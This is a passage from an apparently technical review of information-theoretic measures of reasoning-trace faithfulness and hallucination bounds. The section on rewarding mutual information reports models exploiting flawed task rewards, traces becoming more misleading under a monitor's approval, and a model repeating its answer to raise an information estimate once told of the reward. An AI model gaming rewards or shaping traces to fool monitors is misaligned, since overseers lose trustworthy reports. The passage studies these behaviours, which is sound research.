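| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

As expected, secret approval of an answer raised the final answer's score, and a secret outline raised the score for the whole response. But most of the changes are small compared with the scores the model had without help, so they can show a difference between large groups of responses but probably not whether a particular response relied on hidden help.

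The final answer's score was also higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Some correlation is expected, because a part of the history can supply information about an answer only if the answer was uncertain without it. Neither the answer's score nor the whole response's score was consistently related to correctness.

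The multiplication trace would score well because its final answer depends on the total, and the total on the two products, as the text suggests. Every term in the decomposition is conditional on the question, so information that reaches a step directly from the prompt does not count. The method detects hidden dependence on other parts of the trace, but it can miss a hint that shapes the steps.

### Closing the direct route

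Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to make the route P → C → A the only one. They state their goals as increasing I(C;A) and I(C;A|P) and reducing I(P;A|C). Because they can't calculate these quantities for long texts, they train the model on three substitute tasks:

- predicting the answer from the trace when the question is missing
- giving a different answer when the same question comes with a trace that supports that answer
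- keeping the original answer when the question contains a misleading cue but the trace is unchanged

Wang and colleagues prove that reducing the prediction loss on the first two tasks raises a lower bound on the corresponding mutual information. But that information is a property of the fixed training examples, so a better predictor tightens the bound without increasing the information itself. For the third goal, they prove an upper bound on I(P;A|C), but they can't minimize it directly, so they use another prediction loss instead. The theorems therefore support the choice of tasks but don't guarantee anything about the trained model.

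When the trained model answers, CASE also stops the answer tokens from attending to the question. Wang and colleagues state that this does not remove information about the question from the hidden states of the trace, so that information can still reach the answer indirectly.

The score combines four tests of dependence on the trace and ranges from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was 0.165 originally, 0.217 after training, 0.627 with blocked attention alone and 0.646 with both. Blocking attention clearly raised the score most, but part of that increase follows from how the tests work. One test replaces the trace with dots and checks whether the answer changes. When the model also can't attend to the question as it answers, this replacement leaves it little information to base the answer on.

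Accuracy is more informative, because a model that needed the question would do worse without it. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, CASE averaged 74.9% accuracy, about the same as the best competing method for each combination. This suggests that the trace and its hidden states usually contain enough to answer from. Llama did worse on one test with true-or-false questions, where the method leaves the proposition visible. It changed its answer in 48% of cases when the testers swapped the question and kept the trace, up from 38% originally.

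Blocking attention does not help with the multiplication trace either, because the professor's remark has already produced the false product by the time the model gives its answer.

### How much a trace can help a reader

Anwar and colleagues ask how much better a reader can predict Y, an attribute of the model's output, from the prompt and trace than from the prompt alone. For example, Y could be whether a program the model wrote solves the problem.

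An ideal reader who sees only the prompt guesses the most probable value and is right with probability max p(y|P). With the trace, this becomes max p(y|P,C). Let y* be the best guess with the trace. Since max p(y|P) is at least p(y*|P), the gain for a given prompt and trace is at most

p(y*|P,C) − p(y*|P) ≤ Σ |p(y|P,C) − p(y|P)|,

where the sum runs over all values of Y. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum is at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The average of D over prompts and traces is I(Y;C|P), and an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average. So the average gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

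0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;C|P)), with information in nats.

If Y is a yes-or-no attribute and each value is equally likely given the prompt, a reader without the trace is right half the time, so the trace can improve accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. The bound reaches 50 points at 0.125 nats and places no further limit on the improvement above that. A trace can provide up to 0.693 nats about such an attribute.

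A small change to the proof makes the bound twice as tight. The left side of the inequality is the difference in the probability of a single value, which can't exceed the total variation distance. That distance is half of the sum on the right and at most √(D/2). Therefore

δ ≤ √(I(Y;C|P) / 2),

which reaches 50 points only at 0.5 nats. For balanced yes-or-no attributes, Fano's inequality gives the exact limit, which a trace can reach if it indicates the right value with a fixed error rate:

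| Information (nats) | Original bound (points) | Sharper bound (points) | Exact limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.125 | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 35 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 45 |

Anwar and colleagues use the same inequality to calculate that a trace must carry at least 0.119 bits about a balanced attribute for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

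### Why positive information is not enough

A reader can gain from the trace only if I(Y;C|P) is positive. Since Y depends only on the answer and the prompt, the chain rule also gives

I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|P,Y).

So the trace must carry some information about the answer beyond what is in the prompt, but all of that information may be in the second term. For example, a trace that discusses only a program's variable names helps a reader predict the program's text, but not whether the program works.

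Even information about Y itself may not improve accuracy. Suppose 90% of programs work, and the trace splits them into two equal groups, one where 80% work and one where all of them do. The trace then carries 0.07 nats of information about Y, but the best guess is "works" for both groups, so the reader is right 90% of the time with or without the trace.

A lack of information doesn't show that the model ignored its trace, either. If the model always follows the professor in the multiplication example, the prompt alone is enough to predict the answer 418. I(A;C|P) is then zero, although the answer depends completely on the trace.

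The theory also covers only attributes of the output. Claims of faithfulness usually concern how the model produced that output, such as whether the professor's remark caused the answer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of this process.

Real readers do worse than the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two errors. The *information gap* measures how far the reader's prediction of the answer from the trace differs from the model's actual probabilities. A reader who can't follow the abbreviations in a trace has a large information gap. The *elicitation error* measures how badly the reader judges the attribute of a known answer. For example, a reader might predict a program exactly but fail to notice that it doesn't work.

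The information gap and the elicitation error are both average KL divergences, and the reader's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most the square root of twice their sum. With a combined error of 0.02 nats, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points. The factor of 2 is needed because a reader can give too little probability to the right value and too much to a wrong one at the same time. If the reader uses the model's own probabilities to predict the answer, the information gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger one for current models.

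An ideal reader of the answer would predict Y at least as well as an ideal reader of the trace, since Y depends on the answer. Traces can still be worth reading because they may make explicit what a limited reader would struggle to extract from the answer. Mutual information can't establish this, because it is a claim about usable information.

### Rewarding mutual information in training

Anwar and colleagues also use I(A;C|P) as a reward. For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces, each followed by an answer. If answer a followed trace c, its score is

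ln p(a|P,c) − ln [average of p(a|P,cₖ) over all 16 traces cₖ].

The score is high when a trace makes its own answer much more probable than the other traces do. It requires no labels and no separate critic, because the model supplies all the probabilities. Its average is a contrastive lower bound on I(A;C|P) and cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

If a model reasons carefully and reaches the same answer with certainty in all 16 traces, every score is zero. The reward therefore favours variety in the answers as well as informative traces. Anwar and colleagues also divide each score by the length of the answer, to avoid encouraging long answers. The average then no longer bounds mutual information, and on the mathematics problems it was sometimes negative.

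The experiments used three tasks: writing short Python programs, solving hard mathematics problems, and translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each task had a flaw that allowed some wrong answers to earn full reward. A second language model read the prompts and traces and judged whether the model doing the tasks was exploiting the flaw. Rewarding a model for satisfying such a judge can make its traces more misleading, and the information reward reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

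Another language model scored the final traces for coverage, meaning how fully they account for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Reward used in training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and reader's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, approval and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The information reward raised coverage substantially in Python and Lean, but in mathematics nearly all of the improvement occurred without it. The traces stayed easy to read, scoring above 3.9 for legibility throughout. Coverage measures how complete an explanation looks to a judge, so it doesn't establish that the model followed the explanation.

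When training rewarded the reader's approval but not the information estimate, the estimate and the reader's accuracy moved together, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Python and 0.87 in mathematics. When the information reward was added, the correlation fell to 0.35 and 0.04. Anwar and colleagues see this as a success, because the traces remained informative despite the pressure from the reader. The low correlations also mean that, once training rewarded the estimate, changes in it revealed little about the reader's accuracy.

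In Lean, the two were barely related from the start. The correlation was 0.33 with the task reward alone, −0.10 with the reader's approval added, and −0.42 with the information reward as well. The final results for three of the models show the difference:

| Reward used in training | Information estimate | Reader's accuracy | Answers exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% |
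| Task, approval and information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% |
| True correctness | 0.019 | 79% | 7% |

The estimate was three times as high for the model trained with the information reward as for the model trained for true correctness, but the reader was much less accurate with the first model's traces. Some of the additional information probably came from copying. The complete final translation appeared word for word in 53% of the first model's Lean traces and in none of the second's. Removing the copied passages changed the reader's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Anwar and colleagues interpret the copies as drafts because the model sometimes revised them before answering.

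A model can learn to repeat its answer if it is told about the reward. In a further test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on science questions. With a standard prompt, 4% of its traces contained the answer at least twice. When they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% did, although the information estimate rose only from 0.051 to 0.064.

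The bound on δ applies to the gain over reading the prompt alone, but the experiments report the reader's accuracy, which also depends on how often the model exploits the flaw. In mathematics, training with all three rewards instead of the task reward alone raised the reader's accuracy from 32% to 94%, but it also cut the share of answers exploiting the flaw from 99% to 1.3%. A reader who approved every answer without looking would then have been right about 98.7% of the time, so the 94% is not evidence that the reader learned anything from the traces. The improvement in the answers is clearer. With the task reward and the reader's approval, 1.4% of the mathematics answers were correct, and adding the information reward raised this to 19%, not far below the 24% from training on true correctness.

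## Evidence and repeated answers: bounds on hallucination in a single reply

Mutual information is an average over many prompts, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular reply can be trusted. Pointwise mutual information gives each reply its own score. For a question q, an answer a and a context c, such as a retrieved document, it is

ln [p(a|c,q) / p(a|q)].

The score is positive if the context makes the answer more probable and negative if it makes the answer less probable. Its average over contexts and answers is I(C;A|Q) if p(a|q) is the true average of the model's probabilities over contexts. A model's own prediction without a context usually differs from that average, so using it as p(a|q) makes the mean score an upper bound on I(C;A|Q), the one given by Poole and colleagues.

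Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, proposed this score as a measure of faithfulness in conversations about a document. They define a response as faithful if the document and the conversation so far logically imply it. The score measures something else, which is how much the document changes the response's probability. Take a report that a drug cut the death rate from 12% to 9%, and a user who asks what happened to the death rate:

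| Answer | Probability without the report | Probability with the report | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It fell" | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| "It fell from 12% to 9%" | 0.00001 | 0.4 | 10.6 |
| "It rose from 9% to 12%" | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 8.5 |

The first answer is correct, but its score is negative because the report makes a more detailed answer likely. The third answer contradicts the report but scores almost as well as the second, because a model could hardly have produced its figures without reading the report. In the binding experiments, too, models often chose a wrong value that was in the prompt.

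The score still works fairly well for detecting unsupported responses. Nandwani and colleagues tested it on 11,059 responses from dialogue systems, of which human annotators had judged 23.3% fully supported by the document. Given one supported and one unsupported response, the score ranked the supported one higher about 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the best earlier method they tested on this measure. But at the threshold they chose, 39% of the accepted responses were not fully supported. The unsupported responses included generic replies, which a document barely affects, so the document's influence was probably a better guide to support here than it would be if the errors were misreadings of the document.

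A separate model, BLOOM, calculated the probabilities of responses that other models wrote. A high score therefore shows that the document made the response more predictable to BLOOM, but the document may not have influenced the model that wrote the response.

*Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures to Tame Your LLM Demons* (Halperin, 2025) uses a different measure, which compares topics. It groups the sentences of the context, question and answer into shared topics. It then fits two tables of probabilities, one that turns the context's mix of topics into the answer's and one that turns it into the question's. The "semantic faithfulness" score is 1/(1 + D), where D is the smallest possible KL divergence between the tables.

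This score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, since "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" concern the same topic. Once the topics are fixed, the context also has no effect on the score. The two tables can output the answer's mix and the question's mix regardless of the starting topic, which makes their divergence equal to the divergence between those two mixes. By the data-processing inequality, their divergence can't be lower than this. An answer with the same mix of topics as the question therefore scores 1 whatever the context contains. Halperin tested the score on ten sets of question, context and answer from a company's annual report.

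### The evidence budget

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, compare a model's probabilities with an outside standard of correctness, called the reference distribution. In their setting, a model reads several passages of evidence and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passages support a claim. The order of the passages shouldn't matter, but it often affects the model's output.

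Let P be the reference distribution and S_π the model's distribution when the passages are in order π. Choose an event, such as "the answer is correct", and let p be its probability under P and q its average probability under the model. Then

average of D(P‖S_π) ≥ D(P‖average of S_π) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The first step holds because KL divergence is convex, so averaging the model's distributions before comparing them with P can't increase the result. The second step uses the data-processing inequality. Recording only whether the event happened can make two distributions harder to tell apart, but never easier. The right-hand side, KL(Ber(p)‖Ber(q)), is the KL divergence between two weighted coins.

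Chlon and colleagues call the left-hand side the information budget. To raise an event's probability from 0.10 to 0.95, the budget must be at least

0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90) = 2.139 − 0.145 = 1.994 nats.

Starting from 0.30, the minimum is 0.963 nats, and from 0.02 it is 3.519. For rare events it grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/q).

The inequality is correct, but it gives only a necessary condition. A document can shift a model's distribution by 2 nats towards a false answer as easily as towards a true one, so a budget can't put an upper limit on the error rate. With 2.0 nats and a starting probability of 0.10, the event's probability can rise to at most 0.951. Chlon and colleagues call the remaining 4.9% the "Risk-of-Hallucination", but it is the lowest risk compatible with that budget, and the actual risk could be much higher.

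The theorem provides a useful guarantee when the budget, which measures how far the model is from the reference, is small. If the reference gives the correct outcome a probability of 1, the inequality becomes q ≥ e^(−budget). A budget of 0.02 nats then guarantees that the model gives the correct outcome an average probability of at least 98%.

### Experiments on order, evidence and abstention

In the first experiment, Chlon and colleagues gave two models 3,059 yes-or-no items, each with 3 to 60 short passages, and partly shuffled the passages in 16 ways. Each model's probability varied across orderings, and its average deviation from the mean grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, with a slope of 0.377 for Qwen2-7B and 0.147 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the logarithm is natural, as in their theorem, the slope for Qwen implies that the average deviation rises by 1.13 between 3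 and 60 passages, which is impossible because the average deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5. Three larger models were far less sensitive to order, with slopes between 0.0035 and 0.0082.

Averaging a model's probabilities over the orderings reduced its prediction loss by 0.104 nats for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama. By Jensen's inequality, such averaging can never increase the loss, so only the size of the reduction is informative. The researchers measured the loss on the answer the model had preferred in the original order, whether or not it was correct, so the reduction is not evidence of greater accuracy.

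In the second experiment, every prompt had four passages, and the researchers randomly chose how many of them, from none to three, supported the answer. Going from none to three raised the share of questions the model answered by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy by 45.6 points, and reduced hallucination by 17.6 points. Because the total number of passages stayed the same, this is good evidence that supporting passages help.

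The information budget fell by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage. The definition predicts this, since better evidence brings the model closer to the reference. But the drop conflicts with the researchers' rule for deciding whether a model should answer, which requires the budget to be large enough.

They tested that decision rule in an audit of 528 held-out items, using a version of Gemma-2-9B that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. They fixed the threshold, the orderings and the other settings in advance. The results were:

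| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the system abstained | 24.1% | 20.6–27.9% |
| Hallucination rate | – | 0.0–0.7% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | 80.5% | 76.8–83.8% |
| Agreement between the decision and the yes-or-no criterion | 96.2% | 94.3–97.5% |

The hallucination rate below 1% and the error rate of nearly 20% use different criteria. An answer counts as a hallucination only if it fails the audit's yes-or-no criterion, and as an error if it is incorrect for the original task. Chlon and colleagues note that the two need not coincide. The system answered about 401 items, so about 78 answers were wrong for the task, but almost none of them counted as hallucinations. If "hallucination" meant any false answer, the rate would be near 20%.

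The interval also depends on which items are counted. Zero hallucinations among all 528 items would give an interval of 0.0–0.7%, but counting only the 401 answered items would raise the upper end to about 0.9%.

### Testing the answer-or-abstain rule

The rule compares two quantities. Let q₁ to qₘ be the model's probabilities for the event under m orderings of the evidence, and let p_ref be its probability under the reference.

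- The measured budget is the average of KL(Ber(p_ref)‖Ber(qₖ)), with each term capped at 6 nats.
- The required budget is KL(Ber(p\*)‖Ber(q_lo)), where p\* is the target reliability and q_lo is the lowest of the m probabilities.

The system answers if the measured budget is at least as large as the required one. In the audit, a gold label identifies the correct outcome, so p_ref is 1 and each term of the measured budget is −ln qₖ. If all orderings give the same probability q, the rule has these results for a target of 95%:

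| Model's probability of the correct outcome | Measured budget (nats) | Required budget (nats) | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.52 | 1.11 | Answer |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.24 | Abstain |

The system answers when q, the probability the model gives the correct outcome, is only 0.02, but abstains when q is 0.99. Solving for q shows that the system answers from about 0.0015 up to 0.981 and abstains outside that range. The lower limit comes from the cap. If the required budget were set to zero once q passed the target, the system would also answer at 0.99 and would abstain only below about 0.0015.

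Disagreement between orderings can also cause the system to abstain. Suppose five orderings give the correct outcome a probability of 0.90 and a sixth gives it 0.02. The system abstains because the measured budget is 0.74 nats, while the required budget, which depends on the lowest probability, is 3.52 nats. If all six orderings gave 0.02, the system would answer. So with a gold reference, the rule responds mainly to whether the orderings agree, even if they agree on the wrong outcome.

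The paper's worked example avoids this result by setting the measured budget at 2.0 nats in advance. The system then sensibly answers when q_lo is 0.10 and abstains when it is 0.02. But when the reference is 1 and the orderings agree, the algorithm requires a budget of 2.30 nats in the first case and 3.91 in the second.

A table in the paper's appendix shows the same sensible pattern, with the system abstaining at low probabilities and answering at high ones. The budgets in the table rise from 0.83 nats at an average probability of 0 to 2.95 nats at 1. With a reference of 1, the algorithm can't produce these budgets, even when the orderings disagree. At an average probability of 0.042, the budget must be at least −ln 0.042, or 3.17 nats, but the table lists 1.91. At an average probability of 1, it must be zero, not 2.95. The audit's 96.2% agreement is therefore hard to interpret, since the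 published algorithm doesn't explain why the system would abstain in the right cases.

### The role of the reference distribution

In this method, information about which outcome is correct comes only from p_ref, because the model's own probabilities don't provide it. Chlon and colleagues propose three sources for p_ref: a rules engine or database that gives the correct yes-or-no decision, a tool that returns the correct option in a multiple-choice question, or a check such as a unit test on a finished draft.

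In the first two cases, the system already has the right answer when it applies the rule, so it could just return that answer. In the third, it could release drafts that pass the check and reject the rest. The rule can also release a draft that fails the check. Suppose a program fails its tests, so p_ref is 0, but the model gives it a 0.9 probability of passing under every ordering. The measured budget is KL(Ber(0)‖Ber(0.9)), or 2.30 nats, and the required budget is only 0.017. The ratio is 138, so the system releases the failed program. KL divergence measures the size of a disagreement with the reference but not its direction, so a confident error produces a large budget.

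Chlon and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the reference, and they exclude free text that cannot be checked. If a language model acts as the judge, the guarantee depends on the judge's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They also describe the audit as one test on one fine-tuned model, and limit the method to evidence whose order carries no meaning.

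An outside standard can be wrong or incomplete. If a database lists a former chief executive as the current one, a model that gives the outdated name has zero divergence from the reference. A program can pass every unit test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. A developer could do without a reference by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the evidence, but that would bring back the weakness of pointwise mutual information, which is high for any answer the evidence makes more likely.

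### Dependence between repeated answers

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues test for uncertainty without a reference in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They ask a model a question, put its answer into the prompt, and ask the same question again. The first answer shouldn't affect the second if the model has learned the answer, so if it does, the model is probably uncertain.

The mathematics assumes that true answers to a repeated question are independent. Let P be the distribution of true answers, and let Q(a,b) be the model's joint distribution over its first answer A and second answer B, with Q₁ and Q₂ the distributions of each answer alone. The distance from the truth is

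D(Q(a,b) ‖ P(a)P(b)) = average of ln [Q(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by Q₁(a)Q₂(b) splits this into three terms:

D(Q(a,b) ‖ P(a)P(b)) = I(A;B) + D(Q₁‖P) + D(Q₂‖P).

KL divergences can't be negative, so the distance from the truth is at least the mutual information I(A;B). The method can calculate I(A;B) from the model's own probabilities, without using the true answer. If a model's answers have a mutual information of 0.69 nats, the bound guarantees that the model is at least that far from any truth in which the answers are independent.

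The method also distinguishes ignorance from legitimate variety. If a question has two equally good answers, a model may pick one at random each time. Its answers then have high entropy, but they are independent, so their mutual information is zero and the method doesn't flag them.

But the bound omits D(Q₁‖P) and D(Q₂‖P), which measure how far each answer's distribution is from the truth. In the following example, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and P gives 98% to Canberra and 1% each to Sydney and Melbourne, so that all the distances are finite.

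| Model's two answers | Mutual information (nats) | Distance from the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Canberra | 0 | 0.04 |
| Always Sydney | 0 | 9.21 |
| Canberra or Sydney, chosen by a fresh coin toss each time | 0 | 3.24 |
| Canberra or Sydney by a coin toss, then the same answer again | 0.69 | 3.93 |

The model that always answers "Sydney" is the farthest from the truth, but it has the same mutual information as the model that is always right. A low value therefore doesn't show that a model is close to the truth, although a high value can show that it is far away.

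A high value doesn't prove that a particular reply is false either. In the last row, half of the first answers are "Canberra", which is correct, but the method flags them along with the rest. The independence assumption can also fail. If the model treats the repeated question as a request for a new answer, a good second answer will differ from the first, and the dependence between them is not a sign of error.

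### Tests of agreement as a sign of truth

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the repeated-answer method to programming problems. They used two older models, partly because OpenAI's newest models at the time did not expose the probabilities the method needs. For each problem, they sampled five programs, asked again with each program in the prompt, and grouped programs that behaved the same way. They compared the estimated mutual information with the share of tests that the model's top program passed.

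The correlations were weak. They were −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and −0.17 on easy problems for CodeGen-6B. The version designed for ordinary language had no statistically significant correlation. Semantic entropy did better, at −0.56 and −0.52 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. This simpler method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Sharma and David suggest that it did better because the problems were unambiguous, so there was little legitimate variation in the answers to separate from variation caused by the model's ignorance.

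Their calculation may also have contributed to the weak result. In a worked example with three groups of programs, they report a mutual information of 2.18 nats, although it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The joint probabilities in the example add up to 1.09 instead of 1. If the experiments used the same calculation, they were not a fair test of the method.

Semantic entropy also fails to detect falsehoods that a model repeats consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces five wrong answers with the same meaning. They form a single group, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. Mutual information can't correct this, because I(A;B) can't exceed the entropy of either answer, so it must be almost zero whenever the first answer has almost no entropy.

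Such errors are common enough to matter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers that had high probability and low semantic entropy, on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found more of these errors in Mistral models at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Lower temperatures make a model's samples more alike, so a developer can reduce measured uncertainty without making any answer more accurate.

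Low entropy can also accompany an honest refusal. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions gives "I don't know" as consistently as it gives a well-known fact. Entropy alone then can't distinguish the refusal from the fact, and on questions that ask for citations it pointed in the wrong direction.

Other methods measure the mutual information between an answer and the model's parameters. In principle, a researcher compares the predictions of many versions of the model that fit the training data about equally well. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, explain that disagreement among these predictions tracks distance from the truth only in the ideal case where the assumed family of models is correct, and that this relationship does not hold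 for language models. They also note that a model can repeat an error from its training data or a retrieved document with little uncertainty.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) measured how well uncertainty predicts errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. It used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. An estimate of uncertainty about the model's parameters scored 0.55, an estimate of the variety in the output scored 0.60, and the two together scored 0.63. These scores are better than guessing but far too weak to certify a single reply.

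Detectors can do better when they learn from answers already labelled right or wrong. Fonseca and colleagues trained theirs on internal signals from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Their detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers. Another language model labelled the training answers by comparing each one with reference evidence, so the detector learned about correctness from an outside standard.

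Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared many detectors on the same questions. On Llama-3-8B, the results for one trained detector, called LARS, and for semantic entropy were:

| Task | LARS | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.799 |
| School mathematics | 0.834 | 0.699 |
| Biographies | 0.677 | 0.682 |

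The trained detector had a clear advantage on short answers but none on biographies, where a single reply contains many claims and may mix true ones with false ones.

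## Limits on hallucination from finite memory and missing knowledge

A model that answers from memory will make errors if its memory is too small for the facts. Birthdays, phone numbers and other arbitrary facts follow no pattern, so a model can't replace them with a shorter rule. Specifying one of 365 equally likely birthdays takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take about 8.5 million bits. A model whose parameters carry only half that much information about the birthdays must get at least 38% of them wrong if it answers every question. This bound follows from Fano's inequality and holds regardless of how the model was trained.

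The model can avoid these errors by looking up the dates, or by storing half of them and declining to answer questions about the others. But declining takes memory too. Unless a simple rule, such as the first letter of a surname, separates the stored dates from the rest, the model has to keep some record of which ones it has stored.

### The memory needed to recognise a fact

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated how large this record has to be. They consider u plausible claims, of which n are true. The true claims are chosen at random, so a claim's wording doesn't show whether it is true. The model sees all n facts in training, then gives each of the u claims a confidence score between 0 and 1. If F is the set of facts and W the trained parameters, the memory devoted to the facts is the mutual information I(W;F).

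Let P be the distribution of scores for facts and Q the distribution for false claims. Guo and Li proved that as n grows and the share of true claims shrinks towards zero, the minimum memory per fact is

the smallest D(P‖Q), in bits, among all P and Q that meet the required error rates.

Information theorists call such a trade-off between memory and error a rate-distortion theorem.

In the most important case, the model either accepts or rejects each claim, and a counting argument gives the minimum memory it needs. Suppose n of u possible claims are facts, and the model accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the false claims. In any one memory state, it accepts about εu claims. That state works only if all n facts are among them, which is true for about a fraction εⁿ of the possible sets of facts. Covering every possible set therefore takes at least (1/ε)ⁿ states, or n log₂(1/ε) bits. A model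 could in principle reach this limit with a long list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability ε. About one rule in (1/ε)ⁿ accepts all n facts, and the model needs to store only that rule's position in the list.

The theorem also covers models that reject some facts. The minimum memory in bits per fact is:

| Facts accepted | 10% of false claims accepted | 1% accepted | 0.01% accepted |
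|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

Accepting 1% of false claims may still be too many, because false claims usually far outnumber facts. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so accepting 1% of the wrong dates lets through about 3.6 of them for every correct one.

A developer can make the model abstain more often by raising the score it requires before accepting a claim. This reduces false acceptances, but with the same memory the model must also reject more true claims. Retrieval avoids the trade-off because the facts no longer have to fit in the parameters.

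### Why some false claims get the same score as facts

Guo and Li proved that a model with limited memory minimizes the usual training loss, which is −ln(score) for a fact and −ln(1 − score) for a false claim, by giving every fact the same score x\*. It gives most false claims a score of 0 and the remaining fraction q of them the score x\* as well. This strategy achieves a lower loss than giving doubtful claims intermediate scores. It requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

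Intermediate scores waste memory. If some false claims score 0.3 and no fact does, the memory already separates those claims from the facts, so the model could lower their scores to 0 without using more memory. The only false claims still scoring above 0 would then be those the memory can't distinguish from facts. These must get the same score as the facts, so no threshold can remove them without also removing the facts.

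The shared score depends on how training weights facts and false claims. With 2 bits per fact, q is 1/4. If training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on false claims, the best shared score is 0.8. If it weights claims by how often they occur, with 364 false claims for each fact, the best score is about 0.01. With limited memory, the model must confuse some false claims with facts, but it is confident about them only if training gives rare facts far more weight than their frequency would.

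In one experiment, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters from all other such strings. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string. The networks, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, had far too little memory for this. In the network with one parameter per string, a visible group of false strings scored as high as the true ones. The score distributions required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Giving true strings more weight in training raised their scores but sharply increased false acceptances and reduced the information stored per string. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training emphasize rejecting false claims.

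They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 numbers, either random 13-digit codes or real ISBNs, which identify books. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Across twelve runs, the information used was 14–22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not measurably improve the final trade-off, even for real ISBNs. Both experiments tested whether a model could classify claims, so they don't show how often it would invent facts in ordinary text.

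### From bits to parameters

A model that recognises a billion arbitrary facts and accepts 1% of false claims needs at least 6.64 billion bits. The number of parameters this takes depends on how much each one stores:

| Bits per parameter | Basis for the figure | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Size of a common number format | 0.42 billion |
| 2 | Small networks trained from scratch | 3.3 billion |
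| 0.27 | Added weights, smaller LoRA setting | 25 billion |
| 0.17 | Added weights, larger LoRA setting | 39 billion |

The lower three figures for bits per parameter come from Guo and Li, who note that 2 bits agrees with an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li for memorized random data. Extending these figures to billions of parameters is a rough extrapolation, especially for the LoRA figures, which count only the added weights. The first row is a firm limit, because a 16-bit number can't store more than 16 bits.

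DeepSeek-V3, with about 600 billion parameters, is far larger than any of these figures, so its size alone doesn't imply that it must confuse a billion facts with false claims. But only a small part of a model's memory may store a particular set of facts. Guo and Li point out that learning language and reasoning competes with memorizing facts for the same parameters and reduces the training loss more, and that common training methods discourage pure memorization. Applying the theorem to a deployed model requires an upper bound on I(W;F), and the number of parameters gives only a very loose one.

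### Learned rules and memorized facts

Real knowledge also contains patterns. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother without memorizing it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to worlds that combine such rules with arbitrary ("atomic") facts.

Let Θ be the rules, B the atomic facts, S the training set, and K the selection of facts that happened to appear in it. The information a model retains about its training set is then

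I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;B|Θ) + I(W;K|all facts).

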